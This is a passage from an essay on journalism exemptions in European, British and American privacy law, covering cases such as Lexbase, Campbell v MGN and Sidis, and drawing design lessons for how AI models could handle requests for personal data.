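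Finnish law set no maximum number of names, and the dissent is hard to answer on this point. Both the Data Protection Board and the Helsinki court had at first found the lists lawful. The majority replied that the companies were media professionals and had received a warning. That answers the companies' own complaint, but other publishers still cannot tell from it how many names are too many. The dissenters are less convincing on harm, which they called speculative, although the Ombudsman had acted on complaints from people who felt that Veropörssi had invaded their privacy.

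They worried mainly about who defines journalism. If national courts can decide that a registered newspaper is not doing journalism, a government that dislikes critical reporting can ask them to decide the same about its opponents. Voorhoof (2017), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, also noted the ruling's narrow interpretation of public-interest journalism. An AI developer that wrote its own definition would have similar power over its users, who would have no court to appeal to. It could reduce this danger by limiting what the model produces, as the Finnish order form did, rather than judging whether the user is a real journalist.

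### One income or a million

Finnish authorities have since set more precise limits. In 2013 the Ombudsman accepted that Helsingin Sanomat, a large daily newspaper, was doing journalism when it published tax data on the 10,000 people it considered the richest in Finland. The newspaper had collected more data than it printed, and ran articles about some of the people listed. In the same year the tax authority ruled out orders for the whole database. It capped free electronic data at 10,000 people nationally or 5,000 for a region, and required anyone selecting by earned income to set a minimum of at least €70,000. In 2015 the Helsinki Administrative Court held that a media representative who wanted electronic records on 5.2 million people had no right to them.

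An industrialist's income could therefore appear lawfully on its own in Helsingin Sanomat but unlawfully in Veropörssi's mass listing, although both papers took it from the same public register. Helsingin Sanomat had selected him because he was rich, and readers could judge whether that was a good reason. Veropörssi printed his income along with that of everyone else above a low threshold, so anyone could look up any person on the list.

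A model could apply part of this distinction without knowing who the user is. It could help the reporter find her mayor's earnings in public records, but decline to compile a table of what everyone in his street earns, whatever purpose she gives. A limit on the number of people would still miss some cases. The text service released one person's data at a time, and the Finnish court still refused to treat it as journalism. A chatbot user could also get the whole street's earnings by asking about each house in a separate conversation, where each lookup would seem harmless, much as the companies sent people round the tax offices. It would help if the model also considered why the user had picked a particular person. The model can confirm that the mayor holds office, whereas nothing is known about his neighbour except where she lives.

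## Sweden's publishing certificates and the Lexbase ruling of 2026

The Finnish text service failed partly because a private answer to one customer is not a publication. Until recently, a Swedish company could sell facts about individuals without having to show that this counted as publication. Swedish law exempted its website from the GDPR if the site held a publishing certificate, which cost a few thousand kronor and required no proof of journalism. Several companies used certificates to sell criminal records, home addresses and much else. In July 2026 the EU's judges ruled on one of these services, a database of court judgments called Lexbase, and explained more fully than before how journalism differs from selling data.

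### How a website could leave the GDPR

Sweden protects free expression through laws with constitutional status. One of them, dating from 1991, covers radio, television and some websites. It automatically protects the sites of newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies, and others can apply for a certificate, or *utgivningsbevis*. *Publicera på internet*, a guide from the Swedish Kennel Club (SKK), explains that small firms, private individuals and clubs may all apply. The site needs its own web address and must be aimed at the public in Sweden. According to Sveriges Tidskrifter (2023), which represents magazine publishers, the law treats simple blogs and elaborate websites alike, regardless of who funds them or whether readers pay.

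The Swedish media agency, Mediemyndigheten, handles the applications. Since January 2025 it has charged 4,000 kronor (about €350) for a new certificate or a renewal, under Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om avgifter i ärenden om utgivningsbevis för periodiska skrifter och databaser* (2024). The agency registers the database's name and location, a technical description, the operator, and a publisher who takes legal responsibility for the content. None of these details shows what the site is for, and the agency could hardly investigate that anyway, since Swedish law forbids public bodies to obstruct a publication because of its content.

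Much of this protection suits a small investigative website, since the authorities may not vet its articles in advance or try to identify its anonymous sources. But the certificate also affected data protection, because under a Swedish act of 2018 the GDPR does not apply where it would conflict with the constitutional media laws. The same act exempts other people's journalism from many of the GDPR's articles, but they have to show a journalistic purpose, which certificate holders never had to do. Certificate holders were treated differently because of their status, which almost anyone could acquire.

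An AI developer considering verified access could make the same mistake. Swedish authorities knew who ran each database and whom to sue, which is more information than a chatbot usually has about its user. But that information did not show whether the database did any journalism. Operators could get a certificate without lying because nobody asked about the database's purpose.

### What the certificate holders sold

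Swedish courts have generally given criminal judgments to anyone who asks, even in large numbers. In March 2024, for example, Lexbase asked a district court for a list of all its criminal judgments since the start of February. The court noted that Lexbase had a publishing certificate but questioned whether it should keep supplying such a regular customer (Umeå tingsrätt, 2024). Criminal judgments contain a good deal of information about victims and witnesses.

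People-search sites combine court records with other public data. In the presentation *Personuppgifter och mediegrundlagarna*, Gustavsson (2024), who led a government inquiry into the sites, lists what they show, including a person's identity number, phone number, flat number, income, vehicles and dog, the estimated value of the home, and how long a couple have lived together. Nearly all of this information could be useful to a stalker, while only some of it could be useful to a reporter.

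Some operators were more selective about their customers. The Swedish Supreme Court (2025) described one company, Trobar, that assessed customers before accepting them and did not aim its certified database at private individuals. Customers could use the court records for journalism or research, but also for background checks, and could ask for an alert whenever a particular person's name appeared in a document.

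When parliament introduced publishing certificates, its Constitution Committee worried that they might protect databases that were simply registers of people. The government later proposed two bills to give data about crimes more protection, but neither became law.

### A conviction from 2011

A Swedish court convicted a man known as ND on 17 January 2011. Lexbase published the judgment and kept it online until February 2024. ND asked Legal Newsdesk Sweden, the company behind Lexbase, to erase his data, but it did so only later, under its own storage policy. He had sued in 2023, complaining that Lexbase was still publishing information that the state had deleted from its criminal records register (Eriksson 2026, *Efter förhandsavgörandet*). He claimed 300,000 kronor, about €26,000, for breaches of the GDPR.

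The company replied that it had a publishing certificate. Under Swedish law, this meant ND could pursue only defamation, either as a crime or through a claim for damages. Swedish defamation law can cover true statements that someone is a criminal, but the publisher escapes punishment if the disclosure was justified and the information was true. The judgment against ND was genuine, so his case would have depended largely on whether publishing it was justified. The trade publication PPC Land points out that a GDPR claim requires neither a false statement nor damage to a reputation.

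Attunda District Court, north of Stockholm, doubted that Sweden could limit ND's rights in this way. In March 2024 it referred three questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled against the company on all three.

### Four purposes, and remedies that survive

The first question was whether states may exempt expression other than journalism and academic, artistic and literary work. Article 85(1) requires them to reconcile data protection with free expression, "including" for those four purposes, which suggests that other kinds of expression count too. The court accepted that states must take other expression into account, but held that only the four purposes justify exemptions, because EU lawmakers had chosen them for their function in a democratic society.

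The drafting history supports this reading. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 4 September 2025* (Szpunar, 2025), the European Parliament had wanted to drop the reference to journalistic purposes and allow exemptions whenever they were necessary. That proposal failed, so Article 85 is narrower than a general public-interest exemption. A tenants' group that lists landlords with convictions for violence may well serve the public, but to use Article 85 it would have to show that the list is journalism or fits one of the other three purposes. An AI developer drafting its own clause could choose a wider set of purposes.

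The second question was whether a defamation claim could be ND's only remedy. The court held that it could not, because Article 85 leaves the GDPR's chapter on remedies intact. That chapter lets people file complaints, sue, seek compensation, and challenge a regulator's decision or failure to act. States may set the procedure for such claims but may not add substantive conditions, such as proof of defamation.

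This rule also applies to genuine newspapers. It guarantees that someone independent will decide whether an exemption applied. The people they write about may still lose, because the exemption may have lifted the duty that their complaint relies on.

An AI developer could follow this principle by letting people complain about model answers that concern them, even if an exemption allowed those answers. Unlike ND, who could find his own name on Lexbase, the mayor will never see the conversation in which a chatbot gave out his address. A complaints procedure would therefore be of little use unless the developer also reviewed a sample of the answers given under the exemption.

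### The test for journalism

On the third question, the court had to decide whether selling unedited judgments online can be journalism. It began with its 2008 test, under which the object had to be disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public. It then reasoned that even a broad reading of journalism cannot cover every form of expression, and looked at how journalists produce their work. From the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, including the ruling on the Finnish tax lists, it drew three further conditions:

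- Someone edits or adapts the material, or at least publishes it under an editorial policy.
- Someone checks the factual claims well enough to make them reliable.
- The work complies with the ethical rules and codes of conduct of the profession.

According to ICTRecht's *Case Law Blog Data & Privacy* (2026), a Dutch legal commentary, an activity must meet all of the requirements. ICTRecht expects that traditional news media generally will, but that businesses reselling data from court or land registers will not.

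Charging for access, operating online and dealing in convictions were not the reasons Lexbase failed. A newspaper with a crime reporter and a paid website does all three. The court said that the sensitivity of the data and the number of people who can see it matter only after an activity has qualified as journalism, when a state decides whether journalism needs relief from a particular rule. If sensitivity counted earlier, reporting on abuse or corruption might not qualify as journalism, even though these are among the subjects where reporters most need the exemption.

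The court also explained why the exemption covers research and discarded material. Article 85 refers to processing for journalistic "purposes", not to processing in the course of journalistic activity, so it includes the work needed to produce a story. Journalists gather more than they use because they cannot know at the start which facts they will need.

This makes the test hard for a model to apply. A judge reviewing the finished story about the mayor can see whether the reporter edited it and checked her facts. But the reporter probably asks the chatbot for help at the start of her research, when there is nothing yet to edit or check. The model can apply some of the conditions to its own answer by choosing records relevant to the rezoning, citing them and marking what remains unconfirmed, but it can't verify whether she will do the same with her article.

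The court applied the test to Lexbase and saw no sign that the company edited the judgments, followed an editorial policy or was subject to journalistic ethics, though it left the Swedish court to verify this. It accepted that the documents could be useful to journalists, but held that making such documents available counts as journalism only if they are intended exclusively for journalistic work, and anyone who paid could use Lexbase.

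The word "exclusively" would probably rule out a service like Trobar's too, since both employers and reporters used it. Similarly, a general chatbot that retrieves convictions for any subscriber looks a lot like Lexbase. A research tool open only to newsrooms would have a better claim to an exemption. That is an argument for verified access, provided that the developer checks what its customers do as well as who they are.

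### The Advocate General's shorter route

Szpunar had reached much the same result ten months earlier but stayed closer to the 2008 test. He doubted that Legal Newsdesk met that test. The company added nothing to the judgments and did not seem to be drawing attention to any issue, since it gave the documents only to people who paid. He did not require verification or professional ethics, and he wrote that bloggers and other individuals can in principle rely on the exemption, an assurance the court did not repeat.

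His approach is more generous to amateurs, but it depends on a judge's impression of what the publisher wants. Many newspapers also restrict their articles to paying readers. The court's conditions concern how people work, which is easier to prove, for example with an editor's notes or a request for comment.

Szpunar and the court also differed on how much freedom states have. Szpunar argued that Article 85 never allows a state to declare the whole GDPR inapplicable, but thought states might still restrict some rights in specific circumstances for expression outside the four purposes. The court ruled out any exemption based on Article 85 for other purposes.

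### Bloggers, campaigners and raw documents

The new conditions suit a newspaper better than someone who publishes alone. The retired accountant who exposes politicians' land deals on her website can edit her articles and check her facts, but she may not belong to a press body. Whether she qualifies depends largely on what the court meant about journalistic ethics. When it discussed Lexbase, it asked whether the company was subject to the profession's rules. If that means formal membership of some scheme, it would bring back a status test. In its final answer, the court required only that the disclosure comply with those rules, which the accountant can do by working as a careful reporter would.

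The second reading is more convincing. The court repeated that journalism must be interpreted broadly, and it did not withdraw its 2019 principle that the exemption covers everyone engaged in journalism. Still, a blogger sued for damages would have to argue the point in court, which a large newspaper can better afford. The Swedish law firm Lindahl's commentary *The CJEU Sets Limits on Sweden's Ability to Restrict the Application* makes the test sound easier because it treats an editorial policy as an alternative to journalistic ethics, while under the judgment such a policy can replace editing but not ethics.

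The test covers opinions and ideas, so a campaign group does not lose protection merely by taking sides. But if the tenants' group publishes a bare list of landlords to put pressure on them, a judge may doubt that its purpose is journalistic. The group would have a stronger claim to protection if it published a fact-checked report on each landlord, including the landlord's response.

The ruling matters most for people who publish documents as they receive them. In 2025 Sweden's Supreme Court could still read the 2008 test as allowing the sale of unaltered public records to count as journalism, but the 2026 ruling requires at least an editorial policy. A site that publishes leaked council emails in full can argue that it chose them because they concern a rezoning, whereas Lexbase apparently made no such choice. The duty to verify is harder to interpret for such a site, because the judgment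 does not specify whether the site must check that the emails are genuine or that their allegations are true.

If a publisher fails the test, the GDPR applies in full but may still allow the publication on other grounds. Those grounds are unlikely to help a publisher of criminal convictions, because the GDPR permits the use of conviction data only under official control or with specific legal authority.

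### Swedish courts, regulators and lawmakers

Swedish judges began to restrict the databases before the EU ruling. In February 2025 the Swedish Supreme Court (2025) ruled on a request by Siren, a news agency with automatic constitutional protection, for a large number of documents from criminal cases held by an appeal court. Swedish secrecy law bars an authority from releasing personal data if the recipient will presumably use it in breach of the GDPR. Parliament had intended to exempt media with constitutional protection from this check, since the GDPR did not apply to them. The Supreme Court held that releasing judgments to databases on a large scale, with almost no data protection afterwards, was incompatible with EU law even when the purpose was journalism. Authorities must now assess whether the expected use would comply with the GDPR, whether or not the GDPR binds the recipient.

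The appeal court had released the documents on two conditions. Siren could use the personal data only for journalistic purposes, and could not disclose people's names, identity numbers or addresses to the public or its customers through its database. The Supreme Court dropped the first condition and reworded the second. Under the new wording, Siren may not supply documents or offer searches that reveal those details, but it may still name people in its news articles.

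The remaining condition, like the promise on the Finnish order form, limits the result, which outsiders can check. A rule for models could allow help with an article about named officials while forbidding a searchable list of everyone in the source material. Two of the seven justices would have imposed no conditions, because Siren's editors collected and assessed the documents for publication. A third doubted that any condition could remove the risk. The first two justices have a reasonable point, since Siren might well pass the test the EU's judges set the following year.

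In June 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled for Qura, a legal technology company. Gräsberg (2026), in *Qura vinner i HD*, reports that the court narrowed some of the conditions on the company's access, so that they apply only to documents from criminal cases instead of to all documents.

The first Swedish decision to apply the Lexbase ruling came in October 2026 and involved AI. An administrative court of appeal held that databases of criminal cases with AI-generated articles are not journalism, according to Kindbom (2026), in *Nyhetsbyrå nekas få ut handlingar*. Vivalto, a news agency that used a model to turn court records into articles, therefore had no right to various documents from the prosecution authority, although it held a publishing certificate. A newspaper whose editors select and check what a model drafts would have a stronger case that its work is journalism.

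On 3 November the Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, reprimanded four certificate holders after receiving about 3,800 complaints about them. Karpmyr (2026), in *IMY*, reports that two people-search sites, MrKoll and Upplysning, had not respected erasure requests, and that Lexbase and another site, Krimfup, had unlawfully handled data about crimes. The regulator found that none of the four had a journalistic purpose and that all had to follow the GDPR. Its director said lawmakers never intended certificates to lead to such search services.

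Parliament has been slower to act. In October 2024 Gustavsson's inquiry proposed amending both constitutional media laws in *Personuppgifter och mediegrundlagarna* (Statens offentliga utredningar, 2024). The newspaper publishers' association, Tidningsutgivarna, opposed this in *Betänkandet (SOU 2024:75) ”Personuppgifter och mediegrundlagarna”* (2025) and accused the Supreme Court of judicial activism. The public broadcaster, Sveriges Television, warned that reporters rely on research databases.

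Employers also objected. Almega's *Remissyttrande* (2025) argued that companies run background checks because they need to prevent crime and criminal infiltration at work. That may be a good reason to keep the databases, but it is unrelated to journalism. The parliamentary ombudsman agreed with the inquiry that search services should have less protection, as long as the restriction went no further than necessary. In the parliamentary session before the EU ruling, *Tryck- och yttrandefrihet, massmediefrågor*, from the Constitution Committee (Konstitutionsutskottet), nevertheless recommended rejecting every motion on the subject.

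ND's claim returned to Attunda District Court in October 2026, more than two years after the judges there had referred their questions to the EU Court of Justice. They still had to establish whether Lexbase had an editorial policy or followed journalistic ethics, and the losing side may be able to appeal.

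## Britain's "reasonable belief" test for journalists and campaigners

The Lexbase ruling does not bind British courts because Britain has left the EU. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR. Its exemption for journalism depends more on what a publisher reasonably believed than on how the publisher works. A reporter may set aside a data protection rule if she reasonably believes that her story would serve the public and that the rule would interfere with it. She makes that decision herself, often in a hurry. If someone complains, the regulator or a judge decides whether her belief was reasonable.

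### The four conditions

The exemption is in paragraph 26 of Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets out four conditions in its *Data protection and journalism code of practice* (2023):

1. The publisher uses the personal data for journalism, or for academic, artistic or literary work.
2. The publisher is working towards publication.
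3. The publisher reasonably believes that publication would be in the public interest.
4. The publisher reasonably believes that complying with a particular data protection rule would be incompatible with the journalistic or other listed purpose.

The ICO interprets journalism broadly. It includes members of the public who publish online, and a campaign group can qualify even if it also uses the data for campaigning. The EU's judges were stricter with Lexbase and wanted the documents to be intended exclusively for journalistic work. In Britain, the High Court held in 2018 that Google's search engine is not journalism. For unclear cases, the ICO's *Data protection and journalism code of practice reference notes* (2023) suggest asking what the publication is for, how close it is to the traditional work of the press, and whether the publisher tried to follow journalistic standards such as checking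 facts. The ICO treats fact-checking as one factor among several, though the EU court required it.

As in EU law, the exemption also covers unpublished research. To judge the public interest, the publisher should weigh how likely and serious any harm is, whether the information will help public debate, and how much of it is already public. The ICO accepts that there can be a public interest in celebrity news, not only in politics and crime.

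The fourth condition applies to one rule at a time. The reporter investigating the mayor's land deals doesn't have to tell him about her file, because that would warn him. If he later shows that she has his date of birth wrong, she still has to correct it, because the correction would not hurt the story. An exemption for AI models could work the same way, lifting the privacy rule only for the facts in a request that the story depends on.

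According to a 2018 High Court ruling that the ICO quotes, the publisher must show that it actually believed publication was in the public interest and that this belief was objectively reasonable. It does not have to prove that the belief was correct. The ICO accepts that neither it nor a judge should lightly replace the publisher's view with their own, because reasonable people can disagree.

Someone who only pretends to be a reporter has no such belief, but a model can't detect this. It can better assess whether the belief would be reasonable, because that depends largely on the information requested. An editor could reasonably think that voters should know what land a mayor owns, but would find it hard to argue that they should know about his dental appointments.

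British law tests the belief of whoever is legally responsible for the data, usually a publisher that the mayor can sue. A developer that copied the test would have to decide whether to apply it to the user's belief or the model's. If it applied to the model's, the user couldn't meet it just by claiming a public interest, but the model would have less information than an editor does.

### Naomi Campbell and the Mirror

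On 1 February 2001 the Mirror reported on its front page that the model Naomi Campbell was a drug addict and was attending Narcotics Anonymous. A freelance photographer, hidden in a parked car, had taken pictures of her outside a meeting. Campbell had often told the media that she did not take drugs, so she accepted that the newspaper could correct this by reporting her addiction and treatment. She sued only over the naming of Narcotics Anonymous, the details of her attendance and the photographs.

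Naomi Campbell claimed for breach of confidence and for compensation under the Data Protection Act 1998, whose section 32 contained an earlier version of the exemption. Phillips, Chadwick and Keene (2002) noted in the Court of Appeal's judgment, *Campbell v MGN Ltd*, that no court had interpreted the Act before. The trial judge had awarded her £3,500, including £1,000 for the Mirror's later articles mocking her. According to SCL's *Naomi Campbell*, he thought section 32 protected only work done before publication. On that reading, a newspaper could investigate freely but would become liable once it printed the story.

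The Court of Appeal called this result "totally illogical" and held that the exemption applies before and after publication. It also ruled for the Mirror on the facts. 5RB's *Campbell v MGN Ltd (CA)*, a summary by a media law chambers, explains that the judges saw the details of Campbell's therapy as part of a justifiable journalistic package.

In 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision by three votes to two and restored the damages, as Out-Law's *Naomi Campbell wins privacy appeal in House of Lords* reports. The majority found too little public interest in the additional details, especially as they concerned Campbell's health and publishing them could endanger her recovery. Lords Nicholls and Hoffmann dissented in *Campbell v MGN Limited* (2004) and would have given the editor more freedom. Lord Nicholls thought the details added "colour and conviction" to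 a sympathetic story and intruded only slightly further. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that judges are not newspaper editors and that people could disagree about how much detail the story needed.

However, the House of Lords did not apply section 32. Both sides had agreed that the data protection claim would succeed or fail with the breach of confidence claim, so the judges weighed privacy against expression instead of asking what the editor could reasonably have believed. 5RB therefore considered the Court of Appeal's decision to still be the leading one on the exemption.

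The two questions could easily have had different answers. Of the nine judges who heard the case over its three stages, five sided with the Mirror. A belief that five senior judges came close to sharing is hard to call unreasonable, even if the final court thinks it wrong. In a similar case today, a newspaper could satisfy the data protection exemption and still have to pay damages for misusing private information.

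Campbell's lies about drugs justified reporting her addiction but not where she went for help. A model could similarly help a reporter show that a minister lied about a conviction without looking up his probation appointments.

### Global Witness and the mining company

Global Witness, a small group that campaigns against corruption in the natural resources industry, had reported allegations that BSG Resources obtained a major mining concession in Guinea through corruption. Beny Steinmetz, the company's reported founder, and three other people connected with it asked the group for the personal data it held about them. Global Witness refused, so they sued. They also asked the High Court to order the group to stop using their data, correct it and pay compensation.

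Steinmetz argued that he was so closely connected with the company that any information about it was his personal data. If a court had accepted this, he could have used his privacy rights to see or block almost anything Global Witness wrote about the company. *Campaigning journalism is still journalism*, a post on Panopticon, the blog of the barristers' chambers that represented Global Witness, argues that the claims could have stopped the group from investigating the affair or publishing further reports on it.

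In August 2013, the ICO first concluded that Global Witness had probably broken the law by refusing Steinmetz's request. It changed its mind after receiving new information, according to Inforrm's *ICO backs Global Witness in data protection battle* (2014). Meanwhile, the High Court paused the claims under a provision that protects unpublished journalism, so that the ICO could consider them.

The 1998 Act's exemption covered data used only for journalism, but in its 2014 decision the ICO accepted that a publication could be part of a wider campaign, as long as Global Witness did not also use the data directly for something else, such as selling services. The group could show that it intended to publish because it had already published articles on the mining concession and the controversy was continuing. The ICO readily accepted that the group believed its work was in the public interest,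 since it was investigating alleged corruption by a multinational in a very poor country. The data also concerned the claimants' professional activities, where they could expect less privacy. Handing it over might have shown the claimants where the investigation was heading and made sources doubt that the group could protect them.

The decision carries less weight than a court ruling. 5RB's *ICO finds favour campaigning charity* describes it as an assessment of compliance, and the ICO concluded only that Global Witness was likely to have complied. But the decision shows how a group outside the traditional press can prove its purpose through articles it has already published, which anyone can read.

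The blog post *Are we all journalists?* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2014) asks whether the people who welcomed the decision would feel the same about a fascist group that published private information about its opponents. Such a group might well intend to publish and sincerely believe that it was serving the public, but its belief would also have to be reasonable, and few people would find it reasonable to publish anti-fascists' home addresses. The group would have a better case if it reported that a prominent opponent had embezzled donations. It would be odd for the law to protect that report if the group's enemies wrote it but not if the group did.

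The weakness in this answer is that a judge may not consider the group's belief until the addresses have been online for months. An AI developer should therefore have its model assess whether publication would be reasonable before supplying the information.

### When there is no evidence of a belief

The magazine Hello! relied on the exemption after publishing unauthorised photographs of the wedding of Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones. Mondaq's *Data protection a privacy law by any other name* reports that Mr Justice Lindsay rejected the argument because he found no credible evidence that the magazine had held the necessary belief. Even a good public-interest argument from its lawyers would not have been enough if nobody at the magazine had considered the public interest before publication.

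Sicri v Associated Newspapers, a 2020 privacy case about a publisher's decision to name the claimant, raised a similar problem. The Editors' Code of Practice, a set of rules for newspapers and magazines, required the publisher to demonstrate a reasonable belief that naming him served the public interest and was proportionate to it. The judge found no documents showing this and no reliable evidence that anyone had discussed it. He accepted that editors need not make such decisions formally or write them down. But he said that if there is no record and nobody remembers the decision, a publisher may find it hard to demonstrate anything.

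A reporter who explains to a chatbot why she needs a document creates a dated record of her reasons before publication, with no extra work. Associated Newspapers lacked this kind of record. A liar's explanation looks much the same, so the record is useful only if someone can later compare it with what the user published or did.

### What the code asks publishers to record

Parliament required the ICO to write its journalism code, which came into force in February 2024 and builds on guidance the ICO issued after the Leveson Inquiry of 2011–12 into press ethics. Courts must take the code into account where relevant, but publishers may comply with the law in other ways.

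A publisher that uses the exemption must be able to demonstrate its belief, but the code does not prescribe how. The ICO suggests a policy stating who can make the decision, evidence that staff followed it, and a record of the decision proportionate to the risk, which staff can write afterwards. A newspaper does not need a formal risk assessment for each story and can cover all its undercover work in one. Most routine reporting does not need the exemption, because the publisher's legitimate interests already provide a lawful basis for using the data.

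Publishers must also have regard to any relevant industry code listed in the Act, which names the Editors' Code, the BBC Editorial Guidelines and the Ofcom Broadcasting Code. This brings professional standards into the test without requiring publishers to belong to a professional body. Because the duty is only to have regard to a code, a publisher that breaks one doesn't automatically lose the exemption.

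### Too much paperwork or too much deference

In October 2022, while the ICO was still working on the code, a group of British media organisations objected to the test in a joint response called *ICO statutory review on how personal data is processed*. They said that editors normally consider the public interest before publishing but make most daily decisions face to face, without a written record, and that a note of the conversation might reveal a source. They argued that recording the reasons for every public-interest story that uses personal data would slow publication or even stop it.

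They also complained that people request their own data to intimidate journalists and waste their time. Even if the exemption covers nearly everything a newspaper holds on someone, its staff must still find the documents and check each one.

The final code partly answers the objection about records, since it does not require one for every story. The ICO's earlier *Draft journalism code impact assessment* rated the effect of the draft's specific requirements as neutral and did not attribute that effect to the code, presumably because the Act already imposed the duties. This does little to help an editor who keeps no record and then has to persuade a judge, as Associated Newspapers did. The code does less about access requests, because a newspaper that refuses one must still be able to justify doing so.

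The media organisations wanted Parliament to exempt recognised news publishers from the relevant rules whenever they use data for journalism, with no balancing in individual cases. This exemption would have depended on status as well as purpose, so Global Witness and the retired accountant with the website would still have had to meet the four conditions unless they counted as news publishers. The organisations cited Sweden as one model, less than four years before the EU's judges ruled against its certificates, but their draft was narrower than the Swedish scheme because it still required a journalistic purpose.

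Kultura Press' *ICO and data protection law* (2024) also raises the worry that people who are not journalists will decide what a journalist could reasonably believe, and that their decisions will set precedents. The test partly addresses this worry because it protects reasonable beliefs even when a judge does not share them. Removing outside review would leave the press to judge itself.

The people in the stories have grounds for the opposite complaint. A publisher can keep the exemption even if it was wrong about the public interest, provided its mistake was reasonable. The ICO warns people who want to complain about the media that the exemption can remove their right to a copy of their data. They may therefore be unable to see the evidence. Courts must also pause some claims. In 2017 a judge paused part of James Stunt's case against Associated Newspapers, and Stunt appealed (Etherton, McFarlane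 and Sharp, 2018, *Stunt v Associated Newspapers Ltd*).

There are two good replies. The publisher has to show that its belief was genuine and reasonable, and the Hello! case shows that judges do not simply take its word. People whose privacy is at stake can also sue for misuse of private information, and the court itself then weighs privacy against free expression, as it did in Campbell's case. But few people can afford to sue a newspaper, so most depend on the regulator for protection.

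### The regulator's review

The 2018 Act requires the ICO to review periodically how far journalism complies with data protection law. For the first review, which covered the four years to May 2022, Parliament gave the ICO powers to demand information and inspect newsrooms. Erdos (2024), a Cambridge law professor, explains in *A Clear Oversight?* that the ICO did not use these powers. It relied mainly on published complaint statistics from press and broadcasting regulators, and on two voluntary surveys that only 11 people answered, including Erdos.

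The ICO recorded 488 complaints about journalism between February 2020 and March 2022, or 0.7% of all the complaints it received. It took no enforcement action over journalism during the review period. In its report, the ICO did not say how many of the complaints were justified.

The report found no evidence of widespread poor practice, but it stated that the ICO could not tell whether journalism was meeting its legal obligations. The government's page for the report, *Processing of personal data for the purposes of journalism* (2024), mentions the lack of systemic problems and the limited response from stakeholders, but not this limitation. With so little evidence, the failure to find widespread problems is almost no indication of whether they exist.

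Erdos also criticises the ICO for treating a low number of press complaints as reassuring. The figures from the Independent Press Standards Organisation, the main press complaints body, covered only complaints it had investigated. It investigated 6.38% of the complaints it received in 2018, but only 0.92% in 2022. He accepts the new code could help, but doubts the ICO will enforce it, partly because action against the press can bring hostile headlines.

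The British test lets publishers act on their own judgement because someone can check it later. If nobody checks, careless publishers get the same freedom as careful ones. An AI developer that accepted users' stated reasons would face this problem on a much larger scale. The ICO's next review covers the period to May 2027 and, according to its *Statutory review of the processing of personal data* page, will assess how well people understand and apply the rules now that the code is in force.

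## Newsworthiness in American privacy law

A British newspaper that relies on the journalism exemption must show that it reasonably believed its story was in the public interest. American law usually puts the burden on the person suing, who must show, among other things, that the true but private fact published was of no legitimate concern to the public. Lawyers call this the newsworthiness test, and it makes such cases very hard to win.

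### What the person complaining must prove

The idea of suing over true gossip goes back to an 1890 article by two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who complained that newspapers had turned gossip into a trade. State courts and legislatures later built several privacy claims on it. The standard summary of the claim about private facts is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977). The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its text binds nobody until a court adopts it, as many have. Under section 652D, a person can claim damages if:

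1. someone gave publicity to a matter,
2. the matter concerned the person's private life,
3. the publicity would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and
4. the matter is not of legitimate concern to the public.

The fourth condition serves much the same purpose as the European exemptions for journalism, but it is part of the claim rather than a defence. Utah's highest court adopted it in *Judge v. Saltz Plastic Surgery, P.C.* (2016), as summarised by Justia. Conilyn Judge sued her surgeon after Fox News interviewed her about her cosmetic surgery and broadcast partly obscured nude photographs of her. The court held that plaintiffs in such cases must show that the public has no legitimate concern with the information disclosed, but it let her claim continue.

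An AI developer could not sensibly copy this burden of proof. Judge knew about the broadcast and could hire a lawyer, but the mayor never learns of the conversation about him, so the model would have to consider his side for him.

The first condition, publicity, also limits the American test's usefulness. "Publicity" means telling the public at large, or so many people that the fact is sure to become public. In the institute's examples, a creditor who writes to a debtor's employer about the debt does not invade the debtor's privacy, but one who posts the debt in his shop window does. A chatbot that gives the mayor's address to the evicted tenant, like the creditor who writes to the employer, tells only one person. Section 652D does not address the danger that one tenant poses, because it protects people from wide exposure.

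The second condition excludes facts in public records, such as a marriage or the papers in a lawsuit. The institute gives income tax returns as an example of a non-public record. An American could therefore have a claim over the publication of the kind of income figures that Finnish newspapers print every year.

### The prodigy who became a clerk

William James Sidis lectured to mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies at 11 and graduated from Harvard at 16, and newspapers followed his progress. He came to hate the attention, took work as a clerk and tried to hide his identity. In August 1937 The New Yorker tracked him down for a series called "Where Are They Now?". The article described his untidy rented room in Boston, his curious laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers.

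Sidis sued, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against him in *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940). Nobody claimed that the article was untrue. The judges called it a "ruthless exposure" of someone who had sought seclusion, and accepted that it invaded his privacy by Warren and Brandeis's standards. But Sidis had been a public figure in 1910, and they thought the public could still legitimately ask whether he had fulfilled his early promise. The magazine's motives made no difference. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in *Sidis v. F-R Publishing Corp.* (1940).

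The judges said the result might differ for revelations so intimate and unwarranted that they outrage the community's notions of decency. Comments on a public character's dress, speech and habits would usually not go that far. They reasoned partly that people take an interest in their neighbours' misfortunes, and that a court would be unwise to suppress what the community's own customs allow. On that reasoning, curiosity is almost enough to justify publication, whereas the Finnish judges who barred the mass publication of tax data treated curiosity as a reason against it.

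The American Law Institute used Sidis, without naming him, as an example of lawful publicity. It was less sure about Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, and said only that a newspaper might invade his privacy if it exposed him after 20 years of honest life and ruined him. It also warned that pointing out where someone lives now "raises a quite different problem" from recalling an old event. This is hard to reconcile with the Sidis example, which includes his present whereabouts, but an AI developer would do well to adopt the warning, since a model can explain what a retired official did in 1995 without helping anyone find her house.

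### Whether each fact belongs in the story

In June 1990 a car carrying Ruth Shulman and her son Wayne left a California highway and landed upside down in a ditch. A television cameraman who arrived with the rescue helicopter filmed the rescue without their consent, and the flight nurse wore a microphone. Three months later a documentary series broadcast the footage, including Ruth's voice saying "I just want to die". Ruth was paralysed and still in hospital when Wayne phoned to tell her the accident was on television.

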